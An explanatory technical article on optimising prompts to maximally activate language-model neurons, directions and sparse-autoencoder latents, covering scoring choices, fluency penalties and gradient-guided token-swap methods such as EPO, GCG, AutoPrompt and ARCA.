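# Searching for fluent text that maximally activates a language-model feature

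## What it means to search for text that activates a feature

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. For each prediction, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers that nobody assigned a meaning to. Searching for text that makes one of these numbers as large as possible can give a clue to what it tracks. A program starts from a short prompt, often a random one, tries small edits, keeps those that increase the number and stops after a few hundred rounds. Researchers took the idea from image recognition, where it is called "feature visualisation" or "dreaming". They had to change much of the method for language, because a word can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel can.

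Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, ran such a search on a neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. The prompt "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or" produces an activation of 3.03, while "STV is the best format on TV, the radio and" produces only 0.13. Both prompts are about television, so that topic alone can't explain the high activation. A third prompt, which contains "newest hit" and "streaming online", reaches 2.10. The language of entertainment marketing is therefore a better guess, though one run on one neuron isn't enough to confirm it.

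### Tokens, activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 and Pythia, and stores a long list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The model first replaces each token in the text with its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these lists using information from the surrounding text, so the list for "bank" ends up different after "river" than after "savings". In Pythia-12B, each of these lists has 5,120 numbers.

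A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, and its activation at a given token is the number it outputs there. If a layer outputs n numbers, they are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional activation space, and each neuron is one axis of that space. Looking only at single neurons is somewhat arbitrary. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on image models, reports that random directions in this space often look meaningful too, though less often than the axes do. A direction is a vector v, and the activation of a point x along it is the dot product v · x = v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ. If v has a 1 in one slot and zeros elsewhere, the dot product is the activation of a single neuron.

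A more specific drawback of neurons is that many respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To address this, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a larger set of units, with a penalty that keeps most units at zero for any one token. Each unit is called an SAE latent. Its activation is f(x) = max(0, w · (x − c) + b), where the vector w and the offsets c and b are learned in training. A latent is therefore also a direction, with a threshold below which its activation is zero. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents.

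A feature here can be a neuron, a direction or an SAE latent. Each gives a number for every token in a text, and the search works in much the same way whichever one it maximises.

### Reading a corpus, or writing new text

Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking through existing text. They run a large corpus through the model, record the feature's activation at every token and read the passages with the highest values, which are called the feature's dataset examples. If the top twenty are all about cricket, the feature probably has to do with cricket. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) calls this the standard approach, and *NeuronScope* (2026) still characterises a neuron by the text segments that activate it strongly.

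The method scales well. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 and, for every neuron, showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, meaning that by GPT-4's own grading they account for most of the neuron's strongest responses. The low yield may be due to the neurons rather than the examples, since no short explanation fits a neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean.

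A search can find text that isn't in the corpus. It also intervenes on the text by changing a token and measuring the effect on the activation. *Feature Visualization* argues, for images, that optimisation therefore separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. Cardoso and colleagues make a similar point about text. If a concept appears in the corpus mostly in one language, the top passages will share both the subject and the language, and reading more of them won't reveal which of the two the feature responds to.

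The 2024 Alignment Forum post *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature* gives a small demonstration using latent 234 in GPT-2 Small, chosen for its number. The dataset examples suggested that the latent was related to legalisation. On the first try, the search returned a mostly readable prompt that activated it more than anything in a sample of 3 million tokens, though a sample that small is not hard to beat. Perhaps more reassuringly, the optimised prompts for the latents tested mostly matched the kind of text that the dataset examples had suggested.

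Scanning a corpus takes less compute than search when there are many features to study, because one pass covers thousands of features, while a search must be run separately for each. Thompson and colleagues needed about 200 seconds per run on a single graphics card. At that rate, one run for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons would take nearly two years. Search makes more sense for a handful of features or a newly constructed direction. A corpus also shows a feature's whole range, including weak responses, whereas a search tends to return one extreme.

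### Why gradient ascent gives no valid text

This kind of search is easier with image models. An image is a grid of numbers, and a neuron's activation is a differentiable function of them, so a program can compute how quickly the activation would change if any one pixel got slightly brighter. The program nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, recomputes the rates and repeats. This is called gradient ascent, and every step yields a valid image. Without further constraints, however, the result is noise full of fine patterns that happen to activate the neuron, so many of the techniques that *Feature Visualization* describes push the result back towards natural images.

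Searching for text runs into trouble earlier than searching for images, because words can't change gradually. Bäuerle and Wexler point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can fade from green to red, but nothing lies halfway between the words "green" and "red".

Tokens are discrete, but there are points between their embeddings, so an obvious workaround is to run gradient ascent on the embeddings themselves. A token can be written as a one-hot vector x, as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. If M is the table with one embedding per row, the lookup is the matrix product xM, which is differentiable. Gradient ascent reaches high activations this way, but it doesn't produce text, because the vectors it ends on belong to no token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, measured an average cosine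 similarity of 0.24 between an optimised vector and the nearest real word, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) measured the gap in BERT in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. BERT is a 2018 Google model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers. For each of 924 neurons, they optimised one free vector and also tried every token in the vocabulary. Activation averaged 42.5 for the free vectors and 1.28 for the best single words. But the free vectors had an average similarity of only 0.124 to the nearest word, while "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". Rounding to the nearest word doesn't help either, because for 99.7% of the neurons a different word activated the neuron most.

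Baeumel and colleagues take the thirtyfold gap as a warning against explaining neurons with words, since words reach only about 3% of a neuron's potential. The opposite conclusion is also possible, because in ordinary use BERT receives only the embeddings of real tokens, and its responses to vectors far from any token have little bearing on how it handles text. A search meant to show what a model does with language therefore has to end on real tokens. The comparison also covers only one-word inputs, and longer texts might close part of the gap.

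There are too many possible prompts to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶, prompts of 12 tokens, the length that Thompson and colleagues used. A computer that had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷ of them. Even for a single 12-token prompt, there are about 600,000 ways to swap one token.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

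Almost all of those prompts are gibberish, so a search for readable text needs a measure of how far a prompt is from ordinary language. A language model can provide one because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy of a text is the average of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. It is measured in nats per token (a nat is the unit that comes with the natural logarithm). A token with a probability of 1 adds 0 nats to the sum being averaged, and a token with a probability of 1 in 40 adds ln 40, about 3.7.

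Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, and it is lower for more predictable text. An average of 3.7 nats is a perplexity of e^3.7, or about 40, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

The example is realistic. In the Pile, a large public corpus, Thompson and colleagues found that 12-token slices average 3.7 nats, with a standard deviation of 1.1. One standard deviation above the average is 4.8 nats, a perplexity of 121, and the theatre prompt quoted earlier is below that, at 93.6. These perplexities are high by the usual standards for language models because 12 tokens give the model little context for its predictions.

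The same average gives a rough estimate of how rare readable text is. If each token is roughly a choice among 40 options, there are about 40¹², or 1.7 × 10¹⁹, ordinary texts of 12 tokens. These make up about one in 10³⁷ of all possible prompts of that length, so a search with no preference for fluency has almost no chance of ending on a sentence.

### From blended words to token swaps

Poerner and colleagues tried to search with gradients and still end up with actual words. They searched for five-word inputs to a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. Each position in the input has a set of positive weights over the whole vocabulary that add up to one, and the model receives the corresponding blend of embeddings. The best blend may spread over many words, so they used Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise g to the logarithm of the weights w, divides by a temperature τ, and rescales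 the results to add up to one again, giving softmax((log w + g)/τ). The blend is smooth when τ is high, and nearly all the weight gathers on a single word as τ falls.

On that model, the simpler versions of gradient ascent found phrases with lower activations than a plain search through the corpus did, but the Gumbel-softmax version found phrases with higher ones. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the best phrase in the corpus was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The optimised phrase "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" reached 13.32. It is not fluent, but it includes a reference to motorbikes, which the corpus phrase did not hint at.

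The method worked much less well on BERT. In experiments presented in 2020, Bäuerle and Wexler started from one of the ten sentences in a corpus that most activated the neuron, and the method still could not reliably match the starting activation. In one run, the word "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but its weight dropped to almost nothing while the temperature was falling, and the run ended with a choice among three word pieces that barely activated the neuron. Bäuerle and Wexler also suspected that some neurons are too specialised for gradients to be useful. For example, the word "for" strongly activated one neuron but the word's neighbours in embedding space did not, which leaves the search no gradient to follow.

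Oddly, the same method did fairly well at recovering a sentence from the activations of a whole layer, especially in the early layers. Similarly, Baeumel and colleagues later found that vectors they optimised for 250 to 450 neurons at once were close to real words. A single neuron seems to constrain its input too loosely for gradient ascent to recover a word. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) still blends tokens, but it does so to find a label that predicts when a feature is active, rather than an input that activates it.

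The approach that became dominant came from attempts to fool models. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a news classifier by swapping single characters. The input stays real text throughout, and the gradient is used only to estimate which swap would increase the classifier's error most. In a story about the centenary of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from 57% for "World" to 95% for "Sci/Tech". *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of search to write prompts. The best string it found for making the language model RoBERTa judge film reviews was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which gave 91.4% accuracy, against 85.2% for the paper's handwritten prompt.

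Both of these searches aimed at a model's output. Thompson and colleagues observed that an attack and a "dream" differ mainly in where the target is, and aimed the search at the model's internals. They extended Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a token-swapping attack from 2023, into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which weighs activation against fluency. They tried it on output tokens, neurons and random directions in Pythia-12B, and recommended SAE latents as a next step. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature* took that step within the year. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) describe their work as the first application of such techniques to SAE latents, which overlooks the earlier post. They did add a benchmark of 205 latents from Gemma and Llama models for comparing search methods.

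## Choosing the feature and the score to maximise

A search tries to raise a number called its score, and a badly chosen score leads to prompts that reveal little about the feature. Choosing a feature doesn't fully determine the score, because the feature has a separate activation at every token. For now, the formulas below use the feature's activation at one chosen token, usually the last.

### Formulas for the four common targets

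Let x be the list of numbers that the model holds for that token after some layer. Researchers call this list the residual stream because each layer takes it as input and adds its output to it.

A neuron in Pythia computes f = GELU(w · x + b), where w and b are learned. GELU is a smooth curve that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps negative ones to between −0.17 and 0. Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use SwiGLU neurons, which compute f = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x). SiLU is shaped much like GELU and acts as a gate, which is closed when g · x is well below zero. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as u · x, so it can be strongly negative or strongly positive.

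A SwiGLU neuron needs two searches, one for f and one for −f, because its negative activations can also affect the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a negative activation adds the opposite vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post from Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards "John" in two unrelated settings: prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so a search that maximised it would probably miss both uses of "John".

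For an SAE latent, the score is f = max(0, z), where z = w · x + b is the value before the threshold. The two families of SAEs in ContextBench, the benchmark by Graham and colleagues, use variants of this function. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which returns z if it exceeds a learned threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The Llama SAEs use Top-K, which keeps the K largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero.

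A search can also target any direction v. Thompson and colleagues maximised f = ((x − μ)/σ) · v, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that normalise the residual stream. They drew v at random and found that some directions are much easier to align with than others. To compare results across directions, they measured the alignment of 1,024 random prompts with each direction and converted each alignment a to a z-score, (a − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of those 1,024 values. In practice a researcher would choose a meaningful direction, such as one that separates two personas of a chatbot.

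The fourth target is the model's output. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Thompson and colleagues maximised the gap between the logit of a target token g and the highest logit of any other token, f = m_g − max m_i, where i ranges over all tokens except g. The gap is a better score than the logit alone because probabilities depend only on differences between logits. The target is e^f times as likely as the most likely other token. After "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", the gap for "dog" is 0.97, so "dog" is about 2.6 times as likely as the next most likely token. If "a" replaces "your", the gap falls to −1.58 and "dog" is no longer the most likely next token. The search also had to reject any prompt that contained a variant of the target word, because otherwise it often repeated that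 word.

Graham and colleagues used a simpler gap, between one wanted and one unwanted continuation of a short story. In a story about a hiker, the search replaced a sentence about packing extra water with "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", to make "injured" more likely than "triumphant" at the end. A third word may still be more likely than both. Using the strongest rival instead of a fixed one rules this out.

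### Neurons or SAE latents

The usual argument for targeting SAE latents is that they are cleaner than neurons, and Graham and colleagues call them a more precise unit to target. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a search may return whichever activates it most or was closest to the random starting prompt.

Thompson and colleagues found a mild case of this in neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, which responds to phrases like "for example". Many other prompts can bring its activation up to 5, but above 5 the prompts are almost all about examples. Neuron 1000 in layer 3 is a bad case, because even its strongest prompts are a mixture of words like "nodal" and "subsystem", list markers like "1:" and the word "depending". The search reached a higher activation for this neuron than the best dataset example, which had an activation of 4.6, but the results still gave little idea of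 what the neuron does.

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are much cleaner than this suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By comparison, when Bricken and colleagues rated a small model's neurons for interpretability in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining mixture to growth during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

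The 90% comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how far down the list of activations one looks. For instance, the strong activations of a neuron for the Titanic are about the ship, while the weak ones include other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata treats the number as a rough indication, and inneratom-ai (2026), who replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, still planned to test it at the end of November.

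Weak activations are less of a problem when searching for maximum activation, because the search only visits the extremes. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations on each pass increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and the strongest activations were also the easiest to describe. The layer-10 neuron in Pythia fits this pattern, but the layer-3 neuron doesn't.

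Shone and Dunlap make a different case, based on what neurons add to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result is useful for understanding what a neuron does, but less useful for a search over inputs. The "John" neuron, for example, has one clear output but at least two unrelated kinds of input. A search on it might return a prompt about password cracking in one run and one about the Gospels in the next, and a reader who saw only the prompts would call the neuron mixed. Checking which tokens a neuron promotes adds little work to any search on neurons.

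An optimised prompt for a single neuron, even a clean one, explains very little of what a model is doing with a text. In 23 open models, inneratom-ai counted how many neurons a model must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. SAEs have no obvious advantage here. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing a model's computations.

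Neurons are therefore a more reasonable target than they seemed in 2023, especially in a model that has no trained SAE. The remaining advantage of SAE latents is partly practical. Cardoso and colleagues chose them because public collections already provide the SAEs, along with statistics and dataset examples for each latent, against which search results can be checked. Finding out whether neurons or latents give more informative prompts would require running the same search on matched sets of both.

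### Last token, maximum or mean

A prompt of n tokens gives a feature n activations, a₁ to aₙ. Three common ways to turn them into a score are to take the last one, aₙ; the largest, max aᵢ; or the average, (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n.

Measuring the feature's activation at the last token is a natural choice because, in a left-to-right language model, only that position can depend on the whole prompt. This causes a problem when the search builds a prompt by adding tokens at the end, because the measured position moves with every addition. Cardoso and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a latent that activates only on the token "foo". A search that can only append will produce "foo foo foo", although a better prompt might have a single "foo" at the end and more suitable words before it. Their method, ADAPT, therefore also inserts tokens in the middle.

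If the score is the feature's maximum activation over all tokens, the search doesn't need a position for the activation fixed in advance. Tokens after the peak can't affect the score, so the fluency penalty can shape them freely.

The mean activation over all tokens works well for features that stay active over a whole passage, such as one for French text, but poorly for features that respond to a single token. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one particular word and 0 elsewhere. A ten-token sentence that contains the word once has a maximum of 10 but a mean of only 1, and the easiest way to raise the mean is to repeat the word. The mean is convenient, however, because it splits into a contribution from each token. One of the search methods in ContextBench uses these contributions to decide which tokens to keep while it rewrites the others.

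Scoring prompts by mean activation instead of maximum activation can reverse the ranking of search methods. Graham and colleagues compared methods on 102 Gemma latents, counting only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. When they used the maximum both to guide the search and to compare the results, EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of the latents for which both had a prompt in that range. When they used the mean for both, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents. It also beat the two improved versions of EPO introduced in the benchmark, on 62.7% and 59.8% of latents.

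One plausible reason is that GCG has no fluency penalty to discourage repetition. Another is that the comparison takes each method's best prompt for each latent, and the methods had different numbers of prompts to choose from. GCG had 2,391 prompts to EPO's 1,196 in the tests with the mean, but only 306 to EPO's 838 in the tests with the maximum. The uneven counts may therefore explain some of the reversal, so these results are not enough to conclude that GCG is the better method for features that extend over many tokens.

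Graham and colleagues prefer the maximum, partly because they found that the mean worked worse as a target. Their dataset examples also come from Neuronpedia, a public database that selects passages by their highest activation. These passages often have a low mean activation, so they are a poor reference for scores based on the mean. Dividing the mean scores of EPO's best prompts by the corresponding values for the dataset examples gave ratios with a median of about 4 but a range of −120 to 651, as one would expect if some of the divisors were close to zero.

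### When an inactive latent gives no gradient

The searches in the next section use gradients to guess which token swaps will raise the score, but the gradient of an SAE latent's activation is often zero. The activation is max(0, z), where z is the latent's pre-activation, so its gradient with respect to the prompt is the gradient of z when z is positive and zero when z is negative. If the latent is inactive on the starting prompt, the gradient therefore predicts no change in activation for any swap and can't be used to choose between tokens. If the score includes a fluency penalty, only that penalty guides the search, and the prompt drifts towards fluent text whether or not it activates the latent.

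Most starting prompts are in this position. ContextBench classes a Gemma latent as rare if it is active on fewer than 0.1% of tokens. If random prompts behaved like ordinary text, such a latent would be inactive at the last token of more than 999 prompts in 1,000. JumpReLU is slightly worse because its gradient is zero up to the threshold θ. If θ is 5, a prompt with a pre-activation of 4.9 gets the same score as one with −20. In a Top-K SAE, even a latent with a large value is set to zero if K others at the same token are larger. Neurons have less of a problem because GELU and SiLU flatten gradually and leave a small gradient at moderately negative inputs.

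The simplest solution is to maximise z itself. It has a gradient everywhere, and in an ordinary or JumpReLU SAE it equals the latent's activation whenever the latent is active. Graham and colleagues appear to have done something like this, because some of their scores are negative, and an activation after the threshold cannot be negative.

An alternative is the dot product x · d, where d is the vector the latent contributes when the SAE rebuilds the model's activations. The researchers who searched for prompts for latent 234 in GPT-2 used this score in later runs on Gemma. Their values can't be compared with published activations, because the dot product leaves out the SAE's offset and scaling. The direction d also generally differs from w, the direction the latent reads, so a prompt can score well on x · d without activating the latent much. Anyone who uses this score should run the final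 prompt through the SAE to check the latent's activation.

Neither solution guarantees progress from a bad starting point. The directions of different latents overlap, and Cardoso and colleagues note that this causes interference, particularly at low activations. A rise in z from −20 to −10 may only mean that the prompt has moved towards another latent with a similar direction.

### Maximising two latents at once

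Sometimes the goal is to find a text that activates two latents together. The simplest score is the sum of the two activations, a + b, but a search can maximise it by raising only one of them. An alternative is the L0.1 norm, (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10, which for a given sum is higher when the activations are more equal. The pairs below all sum to 10.

| a | b | Sum | L0.1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
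| 9 | 1 | 10 | about 3,260 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5,120 |

(Strictly speaking this isn't a norm, since it breaks the triangle inequality, but the name has stuck.)

In the latent 234 experiment, the researchers chose this formula after trying the sum, the minimum and the maximum. They replaced each activation a with max(0, a + offset), so that a slightly negative value still gets a gradient but a very negative one can't dominate the score. They then tried to activate latent 234, for legalisation, together with latent 17165, for Wonder Woman. Their best attempt by hand was "Latest: Wonder Woman campaigns for cannabis. If cannabis was legalized Wonder-weed". It activates the Wonder Woman latent on "Wonder-" and the legalisation latent on "weed". The search found a prompt that activated both latents on the token "Wonder", but neither reached its maximum, and the researchers had to reduce the fluency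 penalty to almost nothing to find it.

Cardoso and colleagues used the same norm on latents from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent is active in text about the Marvel films and another in text about magnets. The optimised prompt for the pair includes the phrase "Stark magnet first unveiled as the", which fits both, since Tony Stark is a Marvel character. They also succeeded with pairs in which one latent needs a particular token and the other a general subject. The prompt for the magnet latent and a latent for the token "syn" mentions magnetism and ends in "syn".

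Two latents can't activate on the same token if each requires that token to be a different word. For example, if one activates only on "syn" and the other only on "bit", no preceding text can make both activate at the same position. Summing each latent's maximum over the whole prompt would avoid this conflict, because the two could activate on different tokens. But a high score would then show only that both words can occur in the same text.

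### Matching the scale of the penalty

In most of these searches, the full score is f − λH, where H is the prompt's cross-entropy and λ is the weight of the fluency penalty. H is about 4 nats for ordinary short text regardless of the feature, but the scale of activations differs between features. Cardoso and colleagues found that top activations in Gemma 2 2B vary from latent to latent and are typically much higher in later layers.

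Suppose λ is 1 and a swap raises the activation by 10% but makes the prompt 1 nat less fluent. For a neuron with an activation of 3, the score gains 0.3 from the activation and loses 1 for fluency, so the search rejects the swap. For a latent with an activation of 300, the score gains 30 and still loses only 1, so the search accepts the swap and many more like it, until the prompt is gibberish. Thompson and colleagues warn that their settings assume a target on the same scale as the cross-entropy. The L0.1 norm is an extreme case, because it turns two activations of 5 into a score of 5,120.

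Dividing f by a constant c has the same effect as multiplying λ by c, so a researcher can adjust either one. Without a penalty, the scale of f doesn't affect which prompt scores highest. A natural choice for c is the activation of the best dataset example, which makes the score an activation ratio but requires scanning a corpus. For a new direction with no such scan, the standard deviation of f over 1,024 random prompts is a substitute that takes little compute. This also works for an SAE latent if the search uses the value before the threshold, since the latent itself might be zero on all 1,024 prompts.

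## Using gradients to propose token replacements

The only sure way to learn what a token swap does is to run the model on the new prompt. Thompson and colleagues tested 256 candidate prompts per round for 300 rounds, or 76,800 prompts, in each 200-second run. At that speed, testing all of the roughly 600,000 possible swaps for a 12-token prompt would take about 26 minutes, and the search would have to start over each time it accepted one. A program can instead use gradients to estimate the effect of every swap from one forward and one backward pass through the model, then test only a few dozen of the promising ones.

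### The first-order estimate

Ebrahimi and colleagues derived the estimate for swapping characters in HotFlip, and the derivation is the same for tokens. In the one-hot vector x for a given position, swapping the current token a for b lowers slot a from 1 to 0 and raises slot b from 0 to 1. Let G be the gradient of the score with respect to x. It has one entry per token in the vocabulary, which is the rate at which the score rises as the number in that token's slot increases. If these rates stayed constant all the way from 0 to 1, the swap would change the score by

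G_b − G_a.

The model's first step is to turn x into an embedding, so each entry of G is a dot product: G_b = g · e_b. Here e_b is the embedding of b, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimate is therefore

change in score ≈ g · (e_b − e_a).

This estimate is first-order, meaning it uses only the score's slope at the current token and ignores any curvature between that token and the new one.

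The forward pass computes the score, and the backward pass computes g for every position at once. Multiplying g by the table of embeddings then gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. This multiplication takes little computation. Shin and colleagues point out that it requires as many multiplications as the model's final step, which computes a logit for every token.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also applied the formula to insertions. Inserting a character shifts all later characters to the right, so they treated an insertion as a swap at every position from there to the end of the word and added up the estimates. They divided the total by √(2N), where N is the number of swaps, because otherwise long shifts would have an advantage. The errors of the estimates can also add up, which makes the approach less attractive for long texts. Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, instead picks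 the tokens it inserts from the model's own predictions.

### An invented example

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, the current token's embedding is (0.5, 0.5), and g = (2, −1). The score then rises by 2 for each unit increase in the first coordinate and falls by 1 for each unit increase in the second. Candidate A has the embedding (1, 0), so swapping it in moves the embedding by (0.5, −0.5), and the predicted change in score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5.

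Suppose also that the score is nonlinear in the first coordinate, so that the true change in the score is 2s − t − 4s², where s and t are the movements in the first and second coordinates. The search doesn't have access to this formula, but it can compute the true change for any candidate with a forward pass.

| Candidate | Embedding | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
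| B | (0, 1) | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| C | (0.4, −0.6) | 0.9 | 0.86 |

A search that used only the estimates would choose A, but C is better. The estimates still correctly ruled out B and left two candidates that both improve the score. They ranked those two in the wrong order, but two forward passes are enough to correct that. This is why the later methods use gradients to make a shortlist and then re-score the candidates.

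A program can rank candidates at a single position by g · e_b alone, because g · e_a is the same for all of them. These products are 2 for A, −1 for B and 1.4 for C, which gives the same order as the predicted changes. Subtracting g · e_a matters only for comparing swaps at different positions.

### Why the estimates go wrong

A gradient is most accurate near the point where it was computed, and a token swap is never a small step. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a search for tokens that language models handle abnormally, criticises GCG for overlooking this and proposes considering only tokens whose embeddings are near the current one. This makes the estimates more accurate, but it rules out most of the vocabulary, including any distant token that would help a lot.

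Distance is only part of the problem, however. In the invented example, C is farther from the current token than A (1.10 against 0.71), yet the estimate for C is much better, because the score bends only in the first coordinate and C hardly moves in it. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, combined the two factors in a theorem. They used the same estimate to draw random samples from probability distributions over discrete data. They proved that each step of their sampler is at least c times as efficient as a step that computes every change exactly, where

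c = e^(−LD²/2).

D is the length of the largest allowed move, and L is a limit on how fast the gradient can change. For a simple model of interacting two-state magnets, c is 0.67, so the shortcut loses at most a third of the efficiency. Swapping one token for another moves a one-hot vector by √2, so c is e^(−L), which is 0.37 when L is 1 but only 0.007 when L is 5. Gradients in a deep language model can change very quickly, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for prompts, though the estimate may do better in practice.

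Attention is another, more specific source of error in language models. When a model processes a token, it draws on the earlier tokens with weights that add up to one. If one earlier token already has almost all the weight, a slight change to another makes hardly any difference. The gradient for that other token is then close to zero, even though replacing the token completely can redirect the attention.

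Suppose the model divides its attention between two tokens, and the second token's attention score is 10 lower than the first's before the softmax. The second token's weight is then about 0.00005. A swap that raises its score by 12 would increase the weight to 0.88, but the gradient predicts an increase of only about 0.0005. The gradient can similarly fail to predict a swap's effect when the SAE latent at the end of the calculation is inactive.

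*AtP* (2024) identifies this problem in attribution patching, a closely related technique that uses gradients to predict the effect of replacing an activation inside the model. The paper's remedy for attention is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the calculation. A single change can also have large positive and negative effects that cancel in the gradient, making an important component appear not to matter.

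*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) estimates the effect of every component with gradients, flags the estimates that are likely to be unreliable, and corrects only the flagged estimates by adding a second-order term that accounts for the bend. In the invented example, this term is −4s², and adding it would make all three predictions exact. This is of little use in a prompt search, because correcting each candidate's estimate would take at least as much computation as a forward pass, which gives the true answer.

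### AutoPrompt: test the shortlist

HotFlip used gradient estimates to choose its edits. To compare sequences of several character swaps, it recomputed the gradient after each swap and added up the predicted changes. Each new gradient required a forward pass, but HotFlip still ranked the sequences by their predicted totals.

Shin and colleagues added the check in AutoPrompt. For one position in the prompt, AutoPrompt computes g · e_w for every token w in the vocabulary and shortlists the k tokens with the highest values. It then puts each of them into the prompt, runs the model and keeps the prompt with the best true score. With k = 2, it would shortlist A and C in the invented example and choose C. The check adds k forward passes per step, and Shin and colleagues tried k = 10, 50 and 100.

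Their prompts had to work for many different inputs, such as film reviews, so they computed the gradient on one batch of examples and re-scored the shortlist on another. This makes a token less likely to be chosen because of a quirk in one batch. A search for text that activates a feature scores only one text at a time, so its re-scoring is exact.

Re-scoring corrects tokens that the gradient overrates, but not those it underrates, because they never reach the shortlist. The search is also greedy. It takes the best available swap at each step without looking ahead, and Shin and colleagues say this sometimes makes it brittle.

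### ARCA: average the gradient over several tokens

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, tried to improve the shortlist. They searched for prompts that lead a model to a particular kind of output, and in some experiments they searched for the prompt and the output together. Their method, ARCA, is a form of coordinate ascent that goes through the positions in order and updates one token at a time while the others stay fixed.

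At each position, ARCA draws several random tokens from the vocabulary, puts each in that position and computes the gradient there. It then averages these gradients and ranks every token v by e_v · ḡ, where ḡ is the average. This average replaces the gradient at the current token, which is accurate only near that token, and is meant to describe the whole range of possible tokens reasonably well.

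In the invented example, the gradient is (−2, −1) at A and (2.8, −1) at C, so their average is (0.4, −1). This average gives C a score of 0.76 and A a score of 0.4, which is the right order. But the gradient at B is (6, −1), so if the random draw had been A and B, the average would have been (2, −1), the same as the gradient at the current token, and A would have stayed on top. Averaging over more tokens makes the result depend less on which tokens are drawn. Jones and colleagues used 32 random tokens and then re-scored the top 32 candidates, which was as many as they could reliably fit in memory.

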